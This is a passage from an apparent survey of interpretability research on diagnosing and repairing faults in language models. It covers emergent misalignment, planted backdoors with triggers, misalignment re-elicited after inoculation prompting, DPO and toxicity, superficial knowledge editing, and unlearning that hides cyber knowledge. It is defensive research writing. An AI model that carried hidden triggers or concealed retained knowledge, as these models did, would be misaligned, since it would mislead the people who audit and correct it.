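All these comparisons assume that a direction has one effect and that the strength determines how much of it a model shows. Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this can be wrong. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, that a longer vector means a more intense concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

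Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model toward exactly one of four tasks, depending on which of four multiples of the vector is added. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but whose sum steers toward a third, unrelated task.

The nonlinear functions inside a transformer make this possible. Three neurons that all read the strength m along the same direction can produce

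ReLU(m − 1) − 2·ReLU(m − 2) + ReLU(m − 3)

This sum is 0 up to m = 1, rises to 1 at m = 2, and is 0 again from m = 3 onward. If it promotes one behavior, and other groups of neurons with higher thresholds promote others, the same direction will produce several behaviors in turn as the strength grows. The example shows only that an ordinary network can do this, and Hewitt's vectors may work differently.

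Measuring the gap between detection and control by angle alone leaves out the steering vector's strength, which also affects behavior. The vectors m₁·v to m₄·v all point the same way, so they have the same cosine with any detector, yet they cause four different behaviors. A label such as "the refusal direction" is therefore incomplete without the range of strengths over which it holds. Two steering corrections that work separately also may not work when added together, so developers should test the combination before relying on it.

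One could object that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because gradient descent searched for directions with this odd property, and that vectors taken from average activations or SAEs might behave more simply. Hewitt replies that average activations are strange objects too, that vectors found by gradient descent generally steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. The objection is somewhat persuasive if the question is how a model represents concepts in ordinary use, since gradient descent can find vectors that act through paths ordinary inputs never activate. It is less persuasive for repair, where developers add vectors that the model would not have produced by itself.

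Hewitt's result is compatible with the nearly straight initial rise that Xu and colleagues measured, since a curved response often looks straight over a short enough range. It also doesn't mean that every direction has erratic effects.

### Which behaviors have a small gap

The gap between detecting a behavior and changing it was smallest for code fences, where the model chooses between two possible next tokens and the researchers took their direction from the vectors for those tokens. The gap was next smallest for empathy, which is also a property of what the model writes. The same difference of means detected empathy and often changed it. The gap was large for invented entities and wrong trivia answers. In both cases, the detector responds to something about the question or the model's knowledge, and the model then has to use that information differently.

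This pattern suggests that a detector's direction is more likely to change the behavior when the detector measures a choice about the output than when it measures a fact about the input. The evidence is limited because the studies used different models, vectors and standards of success. Even for code fences, a detector made from average activations pointed in a different direction from the one that controlled them.

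How accurately a direction detects a behavior doesn't predict whether it can change that behavior. Two directions detected invented entities almost perfectly, but steering with one increased fabrication and steering with the other reduced it. Directions that detected empathy equally well steered successfully in most attempts. The angle between directions doesn't predict steering success either. In Nadaf's experiments with differently worded prompts for the same task, the task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variation in how well a function vector worked on a new wording. Adding the cosine between the vectors for the two wordings raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) had already found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code.

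Galeone and colleagues propose reversing the usual test by asking whether a direction that controls a behavior also detects it. The code-fence direction detected its behavior almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. Two behaviors are too few to establish a rule. The test also requires a direction already known to control the behavior, so developers can't use it to predict whether a direction that detects a behavior will also change it.

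The best predictor measured so far of whether steering will work is whether the model can already do what the developer wants. Across Nadaf's tasks, a model's accuracy without examples or steering correlated with its accuracy under steering at 0.72 to 0.87. Function vectors seem mostly to bring out existing abilities, which would also help explain why steering models toward truth didn't give them trivia answers they may never have learned. But the correlation comes from short tasks with fixed answers, and it may not hold for refusals or attitudes.

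A better test would cover many behaviors in one model and, for each, compare the direction from the best available detector with a vector trained to control that behavior. Researchers could add both to the model's activations at a range of strengths, alongside random directions, and score them all by the same standard. Until someone does this, the easiest reliable way to learn whether a detection direction will steer the model is to add it on a small set of examples and measure both the intended change and the off-target effects.

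## Experiments on models with a planted fault

When a repair fails in an ordinary model, it can be hard to tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or was correct but didn't help with the repair. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by training a fault into a model. They then know which examples caused the fault, and they have a copy of the model from before that training, which shows how a fully repaired model would behave. They don't know where in the network the fault is unless they limit which weights can change, as Chang and colleagues did when they planted sentences in chosen neurons. But they can test a suspected location by swapping parts between the faulty model and the clean copy.

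### Emergent misalignment and a feature that tracks it

The planted fault in most of these experiments is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers were insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same fault with insecure code and with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They looked for its cause with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features:

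1. They ran GPT-4o and the misaligned versions on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. From this ranking they took 1,000 candidates.
3. They added each candidate's vector to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while at most 10% of its answers were incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same vectors in the misaligned models and measured how far the misbehavior fell.

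The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona" feature because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its vector made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the faulty models. The rise in its activation also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

One direction therefore served for both detection and control, but it wasn't chosen by detection alone. Step 3 tests control directly, much like the output score that Arad and colleagues used to choose features for steering. The feature also doesn't account for the whole fault. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. No single feature matched the pattern of misbehavior in any of the faulty models.

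Steering can reduce a planted fault without a diagnosis of it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice, up from 0%. Steering it with an honesty vector taken from the clean model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method, a reduction of 41% or 49%.

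### A repair that did not use the feature

Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After they trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. When they trained it on correct health advice instead, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

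This repair didn't need the diagnosis. The researchers chose the examples because they were correct, and gradient descent determined which weights to change, so a developer who didn't know about the toxic persona feature could have made the same repair. The feature was more useful as a warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when at least 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

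The 0.1% figure also overstates how complete the repair was. On a broader set of questions, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so its repair had mainly stopped the fault from spreading to other topics.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether misalignment remains after such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless, helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data, the rate was about ten times as high but still small, at 0.41%, or roughly 10 answers in 2,400. The effect was much larger in models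 trained on a mixture of good and bad examples. With 20% insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the Python format.

*Inoculation prompting*, another remedy that doesn't require looking inside the model, has a similar weakness. During training, the developer puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the bad examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this instruction substantially lowered emergent misalignment in all three settings tested. But Dubiński and colleagues brought the misbehavior back with harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

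Activations can help developers find such prompts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they produced activations closer to those during training. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did. So a diagnosis can improve the test of a repair even when the repair didn't use it.

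### Changing a direction while the fault forms

Casademunt and colleagues used a diagnosis earlier, in a 2025 method called *concept ablation fine-tuning*. They find directions that distinguish a misaligned model from its original, then repeat the fine-tuning while removing those directions from the activations:

h → h − (v·h)·v

Here v is a unit vector. Nothing along v reaches the later layers, so training can't reduce the loss by using that direction. The method cut misalignment by an order of magnitude, but the developer must first train a misaligned model.

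In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found suitable directions before any fault existed. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The words were identical, so the differences in activations reflected what the model took the speaker to be like. Nadaf then used the main directions of difference in several ways:

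| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% when removing random directions |
| Stop the weights from changing along the directions | 26.6% | 26.7% without this limit |
| Remove the directions after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | 1.6% more when removing random directions |
| Add the directions to the original model | Up to 45.4% | None when adding a random vector |

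The same diagnosis prevented the fault completely, removed about a third of it once it had formed, or did nothing, depending on how and when Nadaf used it. Three attempts to edit the fault out of the weights after training also failed. After one edit, adding the directions back made the model misaligned at the same strength as before, and about 97% of the signal that Nadaf then extracted lay in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. All three edits used the same method of translating an activation direction into a weight change. Fine-tuning had concentrated its changes along other weight directions, which Nadaf did not try editing after training, so a better translation might still work.

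The perfect score for prevention may only show that the models failed to learn from the fine-tuning. When the directions were removed, the rate at which the models gave the kind of bad advice they had trained on fell from 90% to 0%. A developer can also get 0% misalignment by not fine-tuning at all, so a preventive method should be judged by whether the model still learns what the developer wants it to learn. A harmless fine-tune did keep its full score under the same removal, but Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence because the score came from the same measure of alignment. The control was also somewhat weak, because it removed the same number of random directions, but these may have carried much less of the model's activation.

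Anthropic's *persona vectors*, also from 2025, use one direction for even more purposes. Like Cadile's empathy vector, each is a difference of means for one trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two of these uses. Developers can monitor how strongly activations point along the vector, or subtract the vector while the model runs to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced.

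To prevent a trait, developers do the opposite and add the unwanted vector during training. Suppose a model's activation along the "evil" direction starts at 0, and ordinary training on bad examples changes the weights until the activation reaches 4. If the developer adds 4 during training, the weights don't need to change to reach 4, and the activation returns to 0 when the developer stops adding the vector. If the developer subtracts 4 instead, the weights have to produce 8 to reach the same total, and the activation is 8 when the developer stops subtracting.

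Something like the last case has happened in a seven-billion-parameter model. Nadaf cites an experiment from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) in which steering away from the misaligned direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment used only one training run per condition, but it shows that steering with a correct direction can make the fault worse if the developer gets the sign or timing wrong.

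Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared persona vectors with other defenses on four harmful datasets and on harmless tasks. Adding the "evil" vector during supervised training prevented emergent misalignment very well and kept answers coherent. But it also made it harder for the models to learn the narrow task, and in reinforcement learning it could stop them from learning the task at all.

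The best defense overall was to mix in harmless examples with a high value of

score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L is a model's average loss on the example's answer, and the small constant ε keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. An example with losses of 3 and 2 scores about 0.5. A high score means that misaligned models assign a good answer a much lower probability than an aligned model does, so training on that example works against the fault. This diagnosis also guides a correction, but it compares the models' outputs and does not locate anything inside them.

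### Attention heads shared by three faulty models

A diagnosis would be more valuable if it also applied to other faulty models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each faulty model, they computed the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched one attention head at a time from the faulty model into the original and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 turned toward that difference.

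Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models. If the rankings of the 368 candidates had been unrelated, the expected number of heads in all three top fives would have been 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. Some agreement was likely anyway, because the models started from the same weights and Haseeb and Tahir used the same pairs of answers for each.

They then let the faulty models write answers while replacing the outputs of the five chosen heads with those of the original model:

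| Training data | Misaligned answers | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads did better than each of ten random sets from the same layers, and the answers were no less coherent. With only ten random sets, the p-value for one model can't be below 0.09, but the result is stronger because all three models agree. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

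For the transfer tests, Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one faulty model into another. They scored each transfer as

(S_donor − S_original) / (S_own − S_original)

where S is the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one when the heads' outputs come from another faulty model, the original model or the model itself. If these preferences are 0.06, 0 and 0.10, the score is 0.6, so the other model's heads have 60% of the effect of the model's own. The average scores for the six possible transfers ranged from 0.59, from the medical to the financial model, to 1.19, from the sports to the medical model.

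The heads therefore have similar effects in all three models. But the transfer tests measured preferences between fixed answers, all written by the medical model, and the effects might differ when the models write freely. The heads may also only pass on a change that fine-tuning made earlier in the network. Using the replacement as a practical repair requires running the original model alongside the faulty one, and someone who has the original could usually just use that.

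### A classifier that relied on gender

Correct examples repaired emergent misalignment without a diagnosis, but in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) considered a fault that the available examples can't repair. The task is to name a person's profession from a short biography, and in the training data gender perfectly predicts profession. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every doctor a man, a classifier that detects gender fits the examples as well as one that detects profession, and more examples of the same kind would not favor either one.

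Their method, SHIFT, finds the SAE features that influence the classifier's answers. A person inspects these features and marks the ones that are irrelevant to the task, and the researchers ablate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of features that respond to feminine pronouns. After the ablation, the classifier has to rely on what remains. The researchers test it on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated, so a classifier that used only gender would do no better than guessing.

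The method helped the classifier generalize better. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that SHIFT reduced reliance on gender more than the baselines did, and that most of the improvement came from the ablation step. The training data did not show which of two equally successful rules was wrong, but the diagnosis gave a person a way to specify it. A developer with balanced biographies could instead retrain the classifier on them. The method also depends on someone recognizing the irrelevant features, which is easier for gender than for a subtle flaw in reasoning.

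### Backdoors in 16 models

A *backdoor* is a planted fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger, such as a phrase, appears in the input. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They were concerned about backdoors in publicly shared models. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. The weights of these models differ from the originals anyway, so a user could easily miss a backdoor added at the same time.

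Earlier work at Anthropic used six questions to build probes that detect backdoored models. Harabor and colleagues steered models along a direction built from the same questions, which worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

This fits the earlier evidence that a good detector doesn't necessarily control the behavior it detects. The test would be cleaner if the direction was also an accurate detector in these 16 models, since its success as a detector was in Anthropic's models.

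A direction built from the trigger worked better. The trigger activates the backdoor, so comparing activations with and without it isolates the fault much more directly than general questions can. But as Harabor and colleagues point out, a user wouldn't know the trigger. Knowing the cause is an advantage of planting a fault, but here it makes the repair look more practical than it is.

Users could try to find the trigger first. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) makes models leak examples they memorized during poisoning and reconstructs triggers from them. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and looked for the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*,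 some techniques detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

Other defenses do better by detecting triggered inputs instead of repairing the model. Probes in *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) recognized inputs containing the trigger with over 95% accuracy, but training them requires examples of such inputs. *Watch the Weights* (2025) doesn't need these examples because it takes directions from the difference between a model's weights and those of the model it was fine-tuned from. Monitoring activations along these directions stopped up to 100% of triggered attacks. In an abliterated model, the weight difference would also include the changes that removed refusals, which could make a backdoor harder to pick out.

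Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Answering a multiple-choice question may require only one correct letter, which a model can still produce when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Studies that use such benchmarks to evaluate steering may therefore underestimate its off-target effects.

### Are planted faults easier to repair?

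Some planted faults are probably easier to diagnose than faults that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with planted behaviors. The difference between their activations and those of the original models revealed the purpose of the training, even on unrelated text. These traces completely overpowered those of normal chat training, which uses more varied data and leaves weaker, more scattered changes. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data into the training as possible without preventing the model from learning the planted behavior.

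*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method used to plant a behavior strongly affects how well interpretability tools can read it, so a tool that works with one method might not work with another. A fault can also be easy to find because it uses something the model already had. Nadaf's directions existed before the fine-tuning, and Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions of existing neurons.

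Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehavior, could produce it with a fixed set of questions, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. They claim only that this type of misalignment is easy to reverse.

A planted fault can still be hard to repair, as the backdoors show. Emergent misalignment appears on ordinary questions, so researchers can diagnose it, correct it and test the correction on the same kind of input. A backdoor, though, is inactive on nearly every input a user would think to try. Under the formal argument, a diagnosis and a repair must concern the same inputs, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't meet that condition.

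Each successful use of a diagnosis relied on a contrast that isolated the fault: a clean copy of the model, two descriptions of the same speaker, or a person's judgment that gender is irrelevant to a profession. Most also removed or weakened something, and none had to supply a fact or skill that the model lacked. Steering failed to do this on trivia questions. Faults that arise in ordinary training may offer no such contrast, because there may be no earlier version of the model without the fault and no agreed description of what is wrong.

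The same repair can also affect planted and unplanted faults differently. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o trained without refusals sometimes recommended suicide to users without being asked, a fault nobody had planted. Fine-tuning on harmless examples had nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning this model on harmless text written by people made the fault worse.

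## Examinations of models after correction

Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, although no diagnosis had guided the choice of which weights to change. Researchers can still diagnose the fault afterwards by examining the corrected model's internals to see what the training did. Behavioral tests can show that the fault has stopped appearing, but not whether it could come back.

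### Removal, bypass and suppression

The comparison requires two copies of the model, from before and after the correction. As Sun and colleagues did with base and instruction-tuned models, researchers can copy one part's activations from the corrected model into the original and measure what share of the improvement carries over. They can also put original parts back into the corrected model and see whether the old behavior returns.

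Such comparisons can reveal three outcomes:

- *Removal:* the model no longer contains what produced the behavior. Bringing it back would take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.
- *Bypass:* the parts that produced the behavior still work, but the model no longer activates them, or it cancels what they contribute.
- *Suppression on tested inputs:* the model blocks the behavior only on inputs like those in training, as the edit to the idle path of the two-path network did.

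All three look the same if the tests resemble the training examples.

Some corrections also rebuild the mechanism that a fault damaged. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) studied a task in which a model picks the right name to finish a sentence. Harmful fine-tuning had corrupted specific parts of the circuit for this task, and retraining on clean data re-formed the original mechanism. This may be a real repair, though traces of the harmful change could persist alongside the rebuilt mechanism.

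### Toxic neurons after preference training

An influential early comparison concerned toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of continuations, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It minimizes

−log s(β·[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

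where s maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The square brackets contain the same difference as the IPO objective that Wang and Veitch used, but DPO keeps pushing it upward instead of toward a target.

Lee and colleagues found a few MLP neurons that promote toxic words. They reported that after DPO these neurons were still in place but less active, because small changes in earlier layers routed activations around them.

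Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from changes in the activations of toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs and tested them on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. A separate classifier scored the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 1. To identify toxic neurons, they trained a probe for toxicity on each model's final layer and chose the 256 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with it. They then set only those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO.

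| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The share was largest in GPT-2 Medium, which Yang and colleagues included for comparison with the earlier study. These percentages describe how DPO works. They do not measure how much toxicity the neurons cause, because DPO dampened the neurons only somewhat, and switching them off completely might have a larger effect.

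Most of the reduction in toxicity came from tiny changes across the whole network. Each neuron adds its activation m times an output vector v, so its contribution to toxicity is m·(v·w), where w is the probe's direction. A neuron with v·w = 1 contributes less if its activation falls from 2 to 1.9. A neuron with v·w = −1 and an activation of −0.5 contributes +0.5, which falls to +0.4 if the activation rises to −0.4. During DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons changed in the direction that reduces toxicity, and the rest changed in the opposite direction.

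Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether their output vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity further than DPO did in two models and nearly as far in the other two. However, every neuron falls into one of these four sign combinations, so the groups mainly describe the direction in which each neuron has to move and don't identify four mechanisms. Lower toxicity was also a likely result because the patch included only neurons that had moved in the direction that reduces it.

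Yang and colleagues still used the analysis to design another correction. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe's direction, positively or negatively, and shifted each activation by 1% in the direction that reduces toxicity. Without changing any weights, this reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other three models. Overlap with real Wikipedia sentences, a measure of language quality, fell slightly, whereas DPO had left it almost unchanged.

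They infer that DPO only thinly masks a model's harmful abilities, so a small disturbance anywhere might bring them back. They found that DPO's changes are small and widespread, which makes this plausible, but they did not test how easily such disturbances restore toxicity.

### Edited models that still give the old fact

Standard tests of weight editing check whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) added context related to the old answer before the question. For instance, after an edit to change who the model names as US president, it gave the new name when asked directly but the old name when the prompt had already mentioned the old president. They call this *superficial editing*.

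The study tested seven methods, including three introduced earlier (fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT) and two newer weight-editing methods, PMET and AlphaEdit. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one of three kinds of added context.

| Method | New answer on the original prompt | New answer on paraphrases | Old answer with added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 80.5% | 49.5% |
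| ROME | 100% | 94.9% | 55.0% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 94.1% | 52.8% |
| PMET | 94.9% | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 83.9% | 72.5% |

With the context that had the weakest effect, the old answer returned in 29% to 40% of cases across the seven methods. Xie and colleagues had selected facts for which this kind of failure occurs, so a developer should expect much lower rates for an arbitrary edit. The reported rates are more useful for comparing methods and studying the cause of the failure.

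To find that cause, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with added context. They then copied the residual stream from the run with context into the run without it, one layer at a time.

In early layers, the added context seems to weaken the new fact. Copying the state at the subject's last token in these layers lowered the new answer's probability. The logit lens also gave a higher −log p(new answer), meaning a less likely new answer, with the added context in roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama. The old answer still ranked below the new one at this token, so the context does not seem to strengthen the old fact there.

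In later layers, certain attention heads bring the old answer to the end of the prompt. Xie and colleagues found that copying the last token's state in these layers made the old answer more probable than the new one, and that this reversal disappeared when they zeroed selected attention layers. They then switched off individual heads whose outputs favored the old answer. Across three models edited with ROME or MEMIT, this lowered the old answer's probability by 16 to 25 percentage points and raised the new answer's by 3 to 14 points.

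They also used singular value decomposition of each head's output matrix to divide the head's output into separate directions. Removing the 10% of directions that most favored the old answer lowered that answer's probability by 8 to 13 points. In unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same procedure lowered the probability of a supposedly forgotten answer from 54% to 29%.

These heads account for only part of the failure. Turning them off in Llama edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%, still well above the new answer's 21%. The heads might also copy the old answer from the added context instead of retrieving it from the weights. Researchers could check this by mentioning a third answer that the model never stored in its weights as the fact. If the model repeated that answer just as often, the failure would more likely reflect a tendency to copy than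 remnants of the old fact.

For a user, the edit fails either way, because people often mention outdated information when they ask a question. ROME and MEMIT change MLP layers but not the attention heads' weights. Based on the diagnosis, Xie and colleagues propose modifying later attention layers or steering their outputs, but they have not yet shown that this produces a lasting correction.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

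Unlearning is stricter than fact editing because the developer wants the model to lose the information altogether. In a case study from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to make them forget WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports the numbers in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

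In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this result. Suppose a model originally knows the answers to a third of the questions and guesses the rest from superficial cues, getting a quarter of those right. Its accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%, and a third of its correct answers are guesses. If unlearning removed all the knowledge but left the cues intact, the model would repeat those guesses and, by chance, correctly guess a quarter of the answers it used to know. It would still rank the right answer first on 1/3 + 2/3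 × 1/4, or 50%, of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A model trained without the material would be a better baseline than chance.

The internal evidence is harder to explain this way. In several models, returning a very small share of the neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. The reset probably stopped those neurons from blocking knowledge that the rest of the network had kept. The neurons are unlikely to hold the answers themselves, since deleting a single fact in the companion study by Shone and Dunlap took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

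新智元 describes two ways the models suppress answers. In the first, suppression depends on the kind of input. Cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test work this way. Four other algorithms, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, block the answer near the output. The answer seems to form partway through the network, and then neurons that are normally active on all text activate unusually strongly and suppress it.

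Behavioral tests also suggest that models can retain hidden knowledge. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a controlled Microsoft Research study in which models appeared to have forgotten information until the researchers changed the questions. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

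Nobody can yet read all the knowledge in a large model's weights, so researchers have to infer whether unlearning has removed a piece of it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing unlearning methods on two-layer networks, where researchers can inspect the encoded knowledge directly.

### Existing neurons in new behaviors

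In their other case study, Shone and Dunlap examined what fine-tuning adds to a model. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models had planted backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits acquired through *subliminal learning*, that is, from apparently unrelated data that another model generated. Fine-tuning mostly reused neurons whose functions pretraining had already established, so interpreting a neuron in the base model can help explain a behavior that the model learned later.

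They tested whether this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors in 68 LoRA adapters, 63 of them public. Of the 68, 58 had a hidden behavior, such as a false belief or a habit of exploiting rewards, and the other ten were clean controls. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, did not know what any adapter had learned. It examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the auditor | Correct findings in 174 audits |
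|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions that fine-tuning changed | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus readings of the changed neurons | 75% |

One model's hidden behavior was to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared in an answer. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

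The 75% figure covers only models with something to find, so it doesn't measure how often the audits raise false alarms on clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using the training descriptions as an answer key. Real corrections may be harder to audit, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that narrow training leaves much clearer traces than broad training.

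The audits are the best evidence here that an internal diagnosis adds something to behavioral tests. With superficial editing, changing the prompt revealed the failure and internal analysis explained it. Multiple-choice questions and retraining had also exposed the weak edits in Guo and colleagues' trials. But developers can only test prompts that someone thinks of, while comparing neurons can reveal a change whose trigger nobody has tried. A diagnosis can therefore help a developer judge a repair or decide which prompts to test next, even if it wasn't used to choose the repair.

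### Fine-tuning designed for tracing

An examination is easier if the training keeps its changes in parts that a researcher can separate. In October 2026, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, introduced a version of LoRA with this aim. Ordinary LoRA adds B·A·x to a layer's output. For any invertible matrix M,

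B·A = (B·M⁻¹)·(M·A)

so the numbers computed between the two matrices have no fixed meaning. TopKLoRA instead adds, up to a constant,

B·TopK(ReLU(A·x))

where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the list (0.2, 3, 0, 1.5) becomes (0, 3, 0, 1.5). Each position, or *latent*, has one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output, so it works as a conditional steering vector. Unlike an SAE, the adapter learns only from the fine-tuning task and doesn't have to reconstruct existing activations.

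Masiak and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones. A trigger tag made the models repeat a hostile phrase. To find the responsible latents, the researchers compared prompts with and without the trigger, ranked the latents, and tested larger and larger groups from the top of the list. A group had to pass two tests on separate prompts:

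- *Necessity:* with the group switched off, the backdoor never appears.
- *Sufficiency:* with every other latent switched off, the backdoor appears about as often as before, within two standard errors.

Switching off the resulting circuits removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. When the adapter covered several layers, the models still followed instructions nearly as well as models not trained on the poisoned data. The circuits were up to ten times smaller than those in ordinary LoRA. In ordinary LoRA, a circuit took up at least half the adapter and was no more specific than a random set of latents of the same size.

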